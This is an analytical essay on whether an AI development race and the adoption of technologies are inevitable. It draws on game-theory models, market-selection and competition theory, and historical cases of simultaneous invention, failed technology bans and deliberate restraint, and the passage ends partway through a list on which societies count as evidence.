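The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival waits, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If its rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by waiting. Racing is better in both cases, so both developers race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both waited.

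In the second game, a developer that races alone gets only 2, because it bears the risk of its own accidents. If its rival waits, a developer now does better by waiting too, which gets it 3. If its rival races, it still does better by racing, which gets it 1 instead of 0. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, both developers waiting or both racing, in which neither can gain by changing course alone.

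The right choice in the second game depends on the probability q that the rival waits. Waiting yields 3 with probability q and 0 otherwise, which averages 3q. Racing yields 2 with probability q and 1 otherwise, which averages 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. Waiting is at least as good as racing when 3q ≥ q + 1, that is, when q is at least one half.

Many people describe AI development as the first game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called it "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because a company that slows down alone risks defeat. That risk exists in both games, since waiting while the rival races yields 0 in each. Telling them apart requires evidence of what a developer would do if it were sure its rival would wait. It would race in the first game and wait in the second.

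Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, work out what puts two countries in one game or the other. Each country develops artificial general intelligence at either a steady or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear a risk that costs them c. A steady country facing an accelerating one still has a chance x of coming first, which is less than half. They find that the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

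(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating while its rival doesn't. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, it equals 2.4. A risk that lowers a country's payoff by 1 is then too small to prevent a race, while a risk that lowers it by 3 makes mutual restraint stable, though mutual acceleration remains stable too. Abraham and colleagues assume that one of the two countries is certain to succeed, so their model describes how countries pursue the technology and can't be used to show that its arrival is inevitable.

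The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar result for superintelligence. If losing control of the system would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, restraint can be stable once the chance of losing control exceeds 10 percent. The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks the chance would have to be well above 50 percent, because a side that built the system secretly and kept control of it would win outright.

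Which game the developers are in depends on the payoff from racing when the rival waits, not on how much they fear losing. But fear of losing does mean that a developer needs more trust in its rival to wait. Suppose that in the second game a developer that waits while its rival races gets −2 instead of 0. If the rival waits with probability q, the average payoff from waiting is then 3q − 2(1 − q), which is higher than the payoff from racing only if q is above three quarters. So people who stress how terrible defeat would be are right that restraint is fragile, but they have not shown that it is impossible.

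Real developers can watch each other and change speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that do this while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The firms care only about profit, but once the leader's technology gets ahead of safety, both face a growing risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At moderate risk, either can be an equilibrium, and at high risk, racing no longer is. In the restraint equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader pauses once it is far enough ahead of safety. A leader that asks for a slower pace could therefore be acting from self-interest, altruism or both.

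Governments can also change the payoffs. A penalty of 1.5 on anyone who races in the first game would cut the payoff for racing alone to 2.5 and the payoff for racing together to −0.5. Waiting would then be better whatever the rival did. Anyone who argues from today's payoffs that an outcome is inevitable has to explain why nobody will change them.

### How the claim can make itself true

A serious objection to Grace's distinction is that people act on what they believe, so developers and governments convinced that they are in a race may behave exactly as they would in a real one. There is plenty of evidence that they are convinced. The White House called its 2025 plan for AI "Winning the Race", and Arbel and Tokson quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "speed wins". An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race even when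 a catastrophe is likely, because they regard certain defeat as worse.

An experiment supports part of this objection. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but raised that player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and there was some evidence that falling behind had the same effect. Whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent had no detectable effect on how often participants chose unsafe development.

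This suggests that accident risk alone may not keep developers in the second game, because people may not respond to the risk as the payoffs imply they should. However, the findings about opponents and position come from exploratory analyses run after the planned tests found nothing. The participants also weren't running AI companies, which have boards, lawyers and months to think. I think the experiment is decent evidence that people react to what rivals do, but weak evidence about how a company would weigh the risk of a disaster.

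The second game shows how these reactions can make a claim of inevitability come true. Suppose each developer first thinks the other will wait with probability 0.6. Waiting is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, so both wait and get 3 each. Then both read an influential essay claiming that nobody will ever hold back, and each lowers its estimate to 0.4. Waiting is now worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so both race and get 1 each. The essay appears to have been right, even though the technology, the profits and the risk haven't changed.

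A developer may race without believing the claim if it thinks its rival might believe it. Suppose that believers always race, and that sceptics expect each other to wait 80 percent of the time. If a share b of potential rivals are believers, a sceptic expects a rival to wait with probability 0.8 × (1 − b). Once b passes 37.5 percent, that probability falls below one half and the sceptics race as well.

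More rivals make restraint harder. If a single developer racing is enough to reduce the payoff of everyone who waits to 0, a developer with five independent rivals should wait only if there is at least a 50 percent chance that all five will wait. For that, each rival would have to wait with a probability of about 87 percent.

Arbel and Tokson call the race with China a possible "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. Each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, which then invests more. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that speeds up to be safe from its rival may end up in more danger.

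In the first game the claim changes nothing, because both developers would race whatever they believed. In the second game, the claim couldn't justify racing if every additional racer made a disaster so much more likely that each developer got −1 when both raced. Waiting would then be better even against a rival that was certain to race. This is the situation in Grace's image if the horses are full of soldiers.

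A self-fulfilling claim can also be reversed, unlike an inevitable outcome. In the second game, waiting becomes the better choice once a player has good evidence that its rival is waiting. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways for countries to verify each other's conduct, and Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each AI company with employee-like access. But when Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities for a time before releasing them, restraint became harder to sustain, because a firm could build a larger lead before its rival noticed.

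## Why firms with the same incentives can choose differently

Firms in a market may respond differently to the same incentive, even when it is large and affects all of them. People who expect every firm to respond alike usually have one of three mechanisms in mind. The first is selection, in which firms that ignore the incentive may lose money and close. The second is imitation, in which firms may copy one another because they are unsure what works or because outsiders press them to. The third is network effects, in which a product may become more useful as more people use it, so that everyone ends up with the same one. Each mechanism makes firms more alike only under certain conditions, which a tester can check.

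### Selection

The economist Armen Alchian gave the classic account of selection in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Alchian argued that managers cannot know which action will bring the most profit, because every action has a range of possible results. But only firms that make a profit survive, whatever their managers were thinking. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only people still driving are on that road. An observer who knew where the petrol was could have predicted this without knowing anything about the drivers.

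This argument gives less reason to expect firms to behave alike than people often suppose. Alchian argued that a firm can survive without making the highest possible profits, as long as its profits are positive, and that it has to beat only its actual rivals, "even if all the competitors loaf". A firm can therefore turn down a profitable practice for as long as it covers its costs. A firm's long survival also doesn't prove that it chose well, because luck alone can produce long survival. Alchian illustrated this with a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million people pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

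Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953. He argued that a business will prosper and expand if its behaviour happens to match what a well-informed profit-maximiser would do, and that any other business "will tend to lose resources" and can survive only if somebody keeps adding money. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a set of papers on how firms evolve, quotes the main passage.

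If Friedman was right, every holdout will eventually disappear, but how long that takes depends on how much profit holdouts give up. Suppose two groups of firms start with equal capital and reinvest all their profits. If one group grows by 10 percent a year and the other shrinks by 10 percent, the growing group has 90 percent of the capital after 11 years. If the slower group also grows, by 8 percent a year, the same shift takes about 120 years. An argument that an outcome is inevitable by a certain date therefore depends on holdouts losing money, not just earning smaller profits than their rivals.

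Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim in his 1964 doctoral thesis. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that whether the claim held in simple models of an evolving industry depended on assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe a later model by Richard Nelson and Winter in which the claim does hold. Prices are fixed, every firm has access to the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting what they earn, so the most profitable way of operating takes over. If prices can change, the claim may fail, because which firms earn most then depends on how much capital each type already has, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

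In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) analysed an entrepreneur who faces uncertain profits and maximises the expected value of dividends. Such an entrepreneur keeps only a limited reserve in the firm, so a run of losses is certain to bankrupt it eventually. Many other policies can still attract investors and give a firm some chance of surviving forever.

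Friedman's claim can also fail when firms are large enough to affect one another, as Schaffer (1989) showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*. Suppose two firms earn 30 each, and one does something that costs it 5 and its rival 20. It now earns 25, but its rival earns only 10 and is more likely to fail.

These theoretical results show that selection can fail to produce uniformity, not that it usually does. There is also some evidence that selection can be slow. According to *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, Carroll and Harrison (1994) built models of competing organisations that were consistent with a large body of earlier data. The models took a very long time to settle, and weaker strategies often survived if they became established early.

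### Imitation and network effects

Firms can also become alike without any of them closing. In *The iron cage revisited* (2000), a reprint of their 1983 article, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell argue that the state and the professions have replaced market competition as the main source of this similarity. In their account, organisations give in to pressure from others they depend on, copy each other when they are uncertain, and hire professionals who learned the same standards in training. Alchian had already pointed out that a manager might prefer to copy because a mistake looks "inexcusable" when it comes from trying something new.

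When firms copy each other, a trend is weak evidence that the practice is profitable. Suppose firms choose one after another between two practices, and each has private evidence that points to the better one 70 percent of the time. If the first two firms choose the same practice, the third should copy them even if its own evidence disagrees, because their choices suggest two pieces of evidence against its one. Every later firm is in the same position. If firms use their own evidence to break ties, the industry settles on the worse practice about 16 percent of the time. Economists call this an information cascade. A person who cites ten adopters as proof of a strong incentive should find out how many of them evaluated the practice for themselves.

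Beckert (2010) argues in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* that outside pressure doesn't always make organisations or countries alike. The United States imposed democratic reforms on Germany and Japan after the Second World War, but colonial powers gave their colonies institutions quite unlike their own because they did not want their subjects to have the same political rights. Beckert adds that a powerful country may want uniformity but fail to get it because it lacks local allies or the means to organise the change. His examples are mostly states, though he expects the same mechanisms to apply to organisations.

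Network effects are a better reason to expect uniformity. Suppose half the users of two messaging services prefer A by 2 points and the other half prefer B by 2 points. Each service is also worth up to 10 points more, in proportion to its share of users. If users are evenly split, everyone stays with their favourite. Once A has more than 60 percent of users, its network is worth over 2 points more than B's (10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2). That outweighs a preference for B, so everyone moves to A. But if the network were worth at most 1 point, B would keep its users however large A grew. B would also keep them if the services let their users message each other, since size would no longer matter.

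When network effects are strong, which product wins depends on which gets ahead early, so the network effects alone don't determine the winner. This is an example of path dependence, in which early events limit later choices. Similarly, drivers in France and Britain have the same reason to use the side of the road that other drivers use, but the French drive on the right and the British on the left.

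Path dependence can also preserve a mixture. In one lottery, a bag starts with one red and one white ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. After thousands of draws the share of red balls hardly changes, but it is equally likely to have settled anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. The economist Brian Arthur used lotteries of this kind to model competition between technologies. Beckert describes a political version, in which people use the resources they get from an institution to defend it. He cites this as a reason countries still differ in their welfare states, vocational training and corporate governance.

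*Prophets of Inevitability*, a 1998 MIT Technology Review column against technological fatalism, points out that household refrigerators could have run on gas. It attributes the success of electric models to the power industry's influence over consumers but does not compare costs, so it may be wrong about the cause. Even if it is right, nearly every kitchen ended up with the same kind of refrigerator. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that one design would dominate but picked the wrong design.

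### When rivals move together and when they move apart

Some firms differ from their rivals because being different is profitable. The economist Harold Hotelling thought that competition usually makes rivals more alike. In *Stability in Competition* (1929), he imagined two sellers on a street, with customers spaced evenly along it. The street can also represent a range of products, such as ciders from sour to sweet.

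Suppose prices are equal and fixed, customers go to the nearer seller, and the sellers stand a quarter of the way in from each end. Each serves half the street. If the left-hand seller moves to the 65 percent mark, the halfway point between the two is at 70 percent, so that seller serves 70 percent of the customers. The right-hand seller can respond in the same way. At least one seller has a reason to move until both stand in the middle. Hotelling thought this helped explain why rival products, political parties and even churches were so similar.

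Fifty years later, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979) found a mistake in the part of the argument where sellers also choose prices. In *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, they proved that when the sellers are close but not in the same place, no pair of prices is stable, because a small price cut can win the whole market. They then changed one assumption, making a customer's travel cost rise with the square of the distance, and found that the sellers move to opposite ends of the street.

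The algebra is short. Let the street have length 1, and let a distance d cost a customer d². The left-hand seller stands at distance a from the left end, and the right-hand seller at distance b from the right end. When both charge their best price given what the other charges, the left-hand seller has

- a profit margin of (1 − a − b) × (1 + (a − b)/3), and
- a share of customers of (3 + a − b)/6.

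With the sellers at opposite ends, a and b are both 0, so the margin is 1, the share is one half and the profit is 0.50. If the left-hand seller moves a quarter of the way toward the other end, its share rises to 54 percent, but its margin falls to 0.81 and its profit to 0.44. The products have become more alike, so customers care more about price and both sellers have to charge less. If both sellers were in the middle, their margins would be zero.

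Price competition therefore gives rivals more reason to differ, while rivals that can't compete on price, as in elections or free broadcasting, have more reason to cluster. Real products also differ in many ways. Irmen and Thisse (1998), in *Competition in Multi-characteristics Spaces*, found that two firms may differ as much as possible in the characteristic that matters most to buyers and match each other in all the rest. So a prediction that every firm will adopt a feature is more likely to be right if the feature is not the main thing the firms compete on.

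Friedman accepted that whether firms can be treated as alike depends on the question being asked. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), he expected that an economist could predict the effect of a permanent cigarette tax on prices by treating all cigarette makers as identical. The same assumption would have given the wrong prediction under wartime price controls. Costs rose while the legal price stayed the same, so identical competitors would have cut production, but production rose substantially. Friedman attributed the increase to each firm's wish to protect its market share and brand. Inevitability arguments usually assume that an incentive affects all firms in the same way, as in the tax example.

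### Five firms and one feature

Suppose five firms each decide whether to include a feature in their product, such as advertising in an AI assistant or tracking in a web browser. Of 100 possible customers, 80 accept the feature and are worth 10 each to a firm that offers it. The other 20 refuse any product that has it and are worth 12 each to a firm that leaves it out. Assume the 80 buy only from firms with the feature, perhaps because revenue from it lets those firms charge less, and that firms making the same choice share their customers equally.

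If all five firms offer the feature, they share 80 × 10 = 800 and earn 160 each. If one firm drops it, that firm gets all 20 refusers and earns 240, while the other four split the 800 and earn 200 each. A second firm that dropped the feature would have to share the refusers and would earn only 120, so the four keep it. The holdout would earn 160 again if it restored the feature, so it stays out. The market settles with four adopters and one holdout, although all five firms want profit equally and face the same customers, so it is true that most firms adopt the feature but false that all of them do.

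With n firms, at least one will hold out if the refusers' combined value is more than 1/n of the accepters' combined value. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Earnings of a holdout | Earnings if it offered the feature | Holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 160 | 1 |
| 14 refusers and 86 accepters | 168 | 172 | 0 |
| Each refuser is worth 7 | 140 | 160 | 0 |
| Half the refusers can't tell which product lacks the feature, so they buy nothing | 120 | 160 | 0 |
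| Leaving out the feature costs an extra 100 | 140 | 160 | 0 |
| Three firms | 240 | 267 | 0 |
| Ten firms | 120 | 89 | 2 |

As more firms share the 80 accepters, each earns less from them, and the 20 refusers become more attractive. The last two rows therefore run against the usual argument that more competition means more uniformity.

Firms could also sell two versions. If a second version cost nothing, all five firms would offer both and earn (800 + 240)/5 = 208 each. Every firm would then offer the feature, but not every customer would have it, because the refusers could still buy a product without it. If the second version cost more than 48, which is one fifth of what the refusers are worth, at least one firm would not offer it.

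The firms in the example are identical so far, so nothing determines which one chooses not to sell advertisements. In practice their costs differ. A firm with no advertising sales staff would have to hire some before it could sell advertisements, so it gives up less by not selling them than a firm that already has the staff.

Owners also differ in whether they insist on the highest return. A second holdout in the example would earn 120 instead of 200. Shareholders who wanted the highest return would object, but a family, a foundation or a cooperative might accept less, and by Alchian's standard the firm would survive if 120 covered its costs. The American fund manager Vanguard belongs to the funds it manages, so it has no outside shareholders who want a profit from the fees, and it has long charged less than most of its rivals.

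A company's charter, the document that sets out its purpose and rules, can protect a choice like this if somebody has the power to enforce it. But a buyer who planned to restore the feature could expect to earn the extra 80 a year that the owner gives up, and so would offer more for the firm. A forecaster should therefore find out who can sell the company and who can amend its charter.

### How long differences last

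Performance varies widely among firms in the same industry, which shows that competition does not remove differences quickly. *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), a review of the research by the economist Chad Syverson, reports that in a typical narrow American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made almost twice as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio was more than five to one.

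Syverson also reported that a plant typically kept 60 to 80 percent of its lead or lag from one year to the next. After five years, about a third of a gap would remain at the 80 percent rate and 8 percent at the 60 percent rate. Measurement error probably makes gaps appear to close faster than they do. Still, the figures suggest that individual plants change position within a few years, while the industry stays unequal because new gaps keep opening.

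Syverson's figures are only indirect evidence about choices, because two plants can differ in productivity by doing the same thing with different skill. In a more direct test in India, researchers gave free management consulting to a random group of weaving plants, whose productivity rose by about 17 percent in the first year. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned nine years after the experiment (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020) and found that the plants that received consulting had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used many more of them than the comparison plants did. Many practices had spread between plants of the same firm, but few had spread to other firms.

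In nearly a decade, neither selection nor imitation had closed a gap that was profitable to close. But the study covered only 17 firms, and tariffs sheltered them from imports, so the result may not carry over to a fiercely competitive market. AI developers copy one another's technical advances much faster, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's first reasoning model. They may not copy choices about products and prices as quickly, because a rival's success with one group of customers can be a reason to serve another.

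### Questions that help to predict uniformity or variety

A useful first check is how strong competition is, especially what happens to a firm that declines to add a feature. If profit margins are 3 percent and the feature is worth 5 percent of revenue, a firm without it makes a loss unless it can find other income. If margins are 30 percent, the owners can afford to refuse. The number of firms needs a separate check because a crowded market can make a neglected group of customers worth serving.

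Differences among buyers matter more than the average buyer's opinion. If all 100 customers mildly dislike a feature, they may all stay, and every firm can add it. If 80 don't mind it and 20 hate it, there may be room for a firm that leaves it out. A survey that reports only average opinion could give the same result in both cases, so a tester needs to know how many customers would switch or pay to avoid the feature.

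Buyers also have to be able to tell the products apart. They can taste whether a cider is sweet, but few can check what a company does with their data. In the example, the holdout needs at least two thirds of the refusers to recognise its product, or it would earn more by joining the others. An independent audit or a trusted label can therefore make a holdout profitable without any change in what customers want.

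Finally, a tester should ask whether one adopter can impose the result on everyone. A café that plays loud music mainly affects people who choose to go there, but a developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous AI model, the numbers that let anyone run it, endangers people who never chose its products. Then an existence claim, that at least one developer will publish, is enough to establish the outcome, and it matters little how many others hold back.

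## Choosing historical comparisons fairly

Economic theory allows for both uniformity and variety, so a tester also needs to know how often similar incentives led to each in the past. This requires a comparison set (also called a reference class), a group of past cases that all meet a stated rule. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the predicted outcome occurred. People arguing about AI usually choose examples without stating a rule. Those who think an outcome is inevitable mention the telephone, and their opponents mention human cloning. Both can be right about their examples without knowing the base rate.

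### Rules for a comparison set

As in the earlier test for the Mechanize thesis, a tester should decide which cases qualify before looking up how any of them ended. To test the claim that nobody can hold back a profitable technology, they might include every technology that at least two companies or governments paid to develop between 1900 and 2000. Someone who starts from remembered examples already knows the outcomes and can easily find reasons to leave out cases that don't fit their view.

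The rule also has to define what counts as a single case. Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as one technology that the world failed to resist, because many countries built and stockpiled them despite efforts to limit their spread. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal website Verfassungsblog, AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas counts national programmes instead. Governments started or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, so restraint was the usual result if each programme is a case. Counting by technology suits an existence claim, while counting by programme suits a majority claim.

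A comparison is fair only if people at the time also recognised the reward. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and Maas lists this as a delay that happened because nobody saw the opportunity. The case is therefore not evidence about whether people can turn down a gain they know about. Anyone testing an inevitability claim needs budgets, patent applications or letters from the period showing that somebody expected to benefit. The same documents help exclude projects that backers dropped because they had concluded the technology would not work.

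The search for cases of adoption needs to be as thorough as the search for cases of restraint. Most adoptions cause no dispute, so they leave few traces in histories of technology policy. A list built from controversies would leave out the ballpoint pen, for example, because nobody campaigned against it.

Finally, a tester should record where each outcome held, for how long and how completely, not just whether it "failed" or "succeeded". Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* says the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and uses this as an example of containment that eventually failed. If that date is right, the restraint lasted more than 250 years after Gutenberg. But it covered only one empire, and it was incomplete even there, since Jewish printers in Istanbul were producing Hebrew books by the 1490s.

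A case can meet all of these rules and still be a poor match for AI. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, raises this objection to Suleyman's comparison set, which is mostly general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that spread through the whole economy. AI may resemble electricity in its uses, but individual tinkerers did much of the early work on electricity. A few very large companies build the most advanced AI, and they do so during a rivalry between the United States and China. Harrison would match cases on who develops a technology, what they stand to gain and why others want to stop it.

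These criteria are sensible because they concern the incentives that the argument is about. However, Harrison also required each case to have a protest movement that might have influenced the result. The resulting cases can show that protest sometimes matters, but not how often. Harrison discloses taking part in AI protests and spending only a few hours on each case.

### Simultaneous invention

The strongest evidence for convergence is that inventors often reach the same result independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Smelters still use the process. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer gave the patent office notice of an almost identical design.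 Barnett and colleagues recount that the office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth.

The sociologist Robert Merton built a general theory on such cases. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that they suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers work on the problem. In 1961 he had gone further, proposing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once are the ones that need explaining (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). His evidence included Henry Cavendish's many unpublished discoveries that other scientists later made again.

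The words "in principle" make Merton's claim hard to refute. He had a point, because once somebody publishes a discovery, other researchers stop looking for it, and some of them may have been close to making it themselves. But this also means that nobody can establish the true rate of independent discovery by collecting examples. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 multiples in 1922, and Merton found 261 in 1961. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists prove only that independent discovery is possible, because their compilers did not survey all discoveries.

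Estimates of how common multiple invention is vary widely, depending on which inventions are counted. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies and reports that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, the writer Brian Potter first took about 190 inventions dated between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, then looked up the history of each. In 105 cases (55 percent), more than one person had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one. In 72 cases (38 percent), more than one had succeeded or come close.

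Clancy reports far lower rates for ordinary research. Structural biologists register nearly every protein structure before publication, and independent teams had worked on closely related structures for 2.9 percent of proteins. Until 2013, the US patent office held a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention, and these proceedings affected only about 0.02 percent of successful applications.

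Importance probably explains much of the gap, because famous problems attract more people. Potter's source includes only inventions with a "profound, global, and enduring" effect on history, so his list contains only successes. That makes it reasonable for asking whether someone else would have invented the light bulb, but it can't show whether every promising idea gets built.

Clancy turns these rates into a rough forecast. If there is a 2 to 3 percent chance each year that somebody else has the same idea and publishes it, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54 and 67 percent. For an important idea with a yearly chance of 10 percent, the chance that nobody does so falls to 12 percent. He concludes that the main trunk of science and technology is fairly robust but the branches and twigs are not.

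Evidence from periods of isolation supports him. During the First World War, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 percent, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. After the Cold War, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, even though he had already asked everyone in America who might know the answer.

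Barnett and colleagues also cite a case of much longer separation. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed apart for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated farms, cities built on grids, currency, the number zero, and tax collectors. Kevin Kelly similarly argues on The Technium that technologies on isolated continents converged on a set order.

These striking similarities don't amount to a measured rate, because Barnett and colleagues list the things that matched. A fairer test would begin with a list of technologies drawn up without regard to either society and count the mismatches too. There are also very few independent cases to count. Spain got its zero from India by way of the Arab world, so the comparison is between Mesoamerica and a network of Old World societies that had borrowed from one another for millennia.

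### Inventing a technology and using it

Even if people always invented the same technologies, that would not determine how they used them. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if the history of life could be rerun, the result would be radically different. Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* applies the same thought experiment to technology and reaches a more moderate view.

Clancy argues that technology could develop differently in a rerun of history because inventors can combine existing parts in an enormous number of ways and explore these combinations haphazardly. A few of the options they find get an early lead, often by accident, and path dependence preserves it. There are also reasons to expect a similar result: useful combinations may be rare, people can reach the same laws of nature by many routes, and inventors can look ahead in a way that evolution can't. Clancy expects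 the major kinds of technology to turn up eventually in any rerun, but their timing, order and details could differ a great deal.

If he is right, Hall and Héroult's double discovery makes it very likely that somebody would have found their process. It does not show how much aluminium people would use, which countries would make it or what rules smelters would follow. Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence for an existence claim about inventing something, but weak evidence for a majority or universal claim about using it.

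### Failed attempts at control

Failed bans are more relevant comparisons, since they involve people who wanted a technology and governments that tried to restrict it. Barnett and colleagues give three main examples. Catholic monarchs in the 15th and 16th centuries tried to control printing through licences and censorship, but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers got the designs out, and industries grew in the rest of Europe and the United States. In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Encryption software spread over the internet anyway.

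Encryption fits Barnett and colleagues' thesis best, because the controls failed quickly and almost everywhere. Printing is more mixed. Protestantism spread across northern Europe but made little headway in Spain or Italy, where Catholic authorities also censored books. Censorship may not explain the difference, but recording the whole case as "failed" would hide it. The monarchs also licensed printers instead of abolishing presses, so they were trying to control how printing was used rather than do without it. Barnett and colleagues don't estimate how long the machinery ban delayed foreign competitors.

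In all three cases, people could smuggle or send the forbidden thing across a border as a book, a drawing or a file. Controls might last longer on a technology that needs rare materials or a huge factory. A comparison set of easily copied things would overstate how often controls fail in general.

### Maas's survey of restraint and delay

In comments on an online forum, Maas described a working list of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, declined to develop or abandoned a technology. He rated each for how strong the restraint was and how well it carries over to advanced AI. He calls these ratings subjective and says many of the cases need much more investigation.

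In *Paths Untaken*, Maas sorts the delays by cause. Some inventions, like the flying shuttle, came late because people failed to notice the opportunity. Legal uncertainty held back mechanised sawmills in England for centuries, because people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Governments imposed other delays directly, as when Japan's shoguns restricted firearms for 250 years. Political infighting slowed India's nuclear weapons programme and the Soviet Union's first long-range missiles. An earlier choice of technology can also draw money away from an alternative, and this may have set back neural networks, the basis of today's AI, by decades. The last cause he lists is local culture.

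He lists deliberate refusals separately. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. A Soviet committee cancelled an early computer network called OGAS. The physicist Edward Teller's plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima were never carried out.

Maas argues that people underestimate how common such cases are because they tend to forget technologies that nobody built. Histories give more space to new weapons and broken treaties than to abandoned proposals. This is a form of survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that survived. Later observers may also wrongly assume that a government dropped a project because it could never have worked.

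The argument is convincing about what people forget, but it doesn't establish how many cases are missing. Some forgotten projects were hopeless, and some quiet attempts at restraint must have failed without leaving a record. Maas's list has the same defect as the lists of simultaneous inventions, because he searched for cases of restraint and didn't count the adoptions. He doesn't claim the list settles the matter for AI. He notes that unilateral restraint was easier when a technology had no profitable uses during its development, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are weaker or missing for AI.

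Two criticisms apply to many entries. The first is that a setback in one country may only have let another take the lead, without slowing the technology worldwide. Coding each case by place deals with this. The second is harder to answer: a technology may have lost because it was worse, in which case nobody gave up a gain by abandoning it.

Early electric cars are the most disputed example. In 1900, petrol cars made up 22 percent of American production and electric and steam cars made up the rest, but within a decade petrol dominated. Maas attributes this change to culture, because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring, though a sceptic would blame the batteries.

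In *Electric cars were once marketed as ‘women’s cars’*, the economic historian Josef Taalbi used advertisements from 1900 to 1919 to check the cultural explanation for the electric car's decline. Manufacturers aimed 22 percent of electric cars at women between 1900 and 1904, but 77 percent in the 1910s, when petrol cars were already winning. So the feminine image can't have started the decline, though Taalbi thinks it made a comeback harder.

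The evidence also doesn't fit well with the view that electric cars failed simply because they were inferior. In *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) emphasise access to electricity, using data on more than 36,000 car models made between 1895 and 1942. In an article for Scientific American, they write that electric cars cost more than petrol cars but not relative to their performance, and that in the 1910s they could travel about 90 miles on a charge. According to Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, the study suggests that electric cars might have won 68 to 79 percent of the market if the grid had developed twenty years earlier. This estimate is counterfactual, and Taalbi accepts that range and speed mattered more once people began touring the countryside.

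On this evidence, a strict rule would exclude electric cars from cases of restraint, because buyers and manufacturers were not turning down a better product. They belong with cases of path dependence, where the question is whether the same design would have won with different timing.

### Which societies count as evidence

Some people would exclude many cases of divergence because they come from premodern societies. In *No True Scotland*, Maas compares this to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a generalisation by declaring that counterexamples are not genuine. One of his examples is Cahokia, a powerful and complex North American society that had no writing. A determinist could reply that Cahokia was not a real technological civilisation.

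Maas considers five ways to draw that line and rejects them all:

- **Familiar trappings, such as stone monuments and standing armies.** If having certain technologies is what makes a society a civilisation, it is circular to say that all civilisations converged on them.
- **Lasting art.** This favours stone over wood. In the second century the Kushan people built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, and lightning eventually burned them down.
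- **Good treatment of their own people.** Oppressive societies also developed important technologies.
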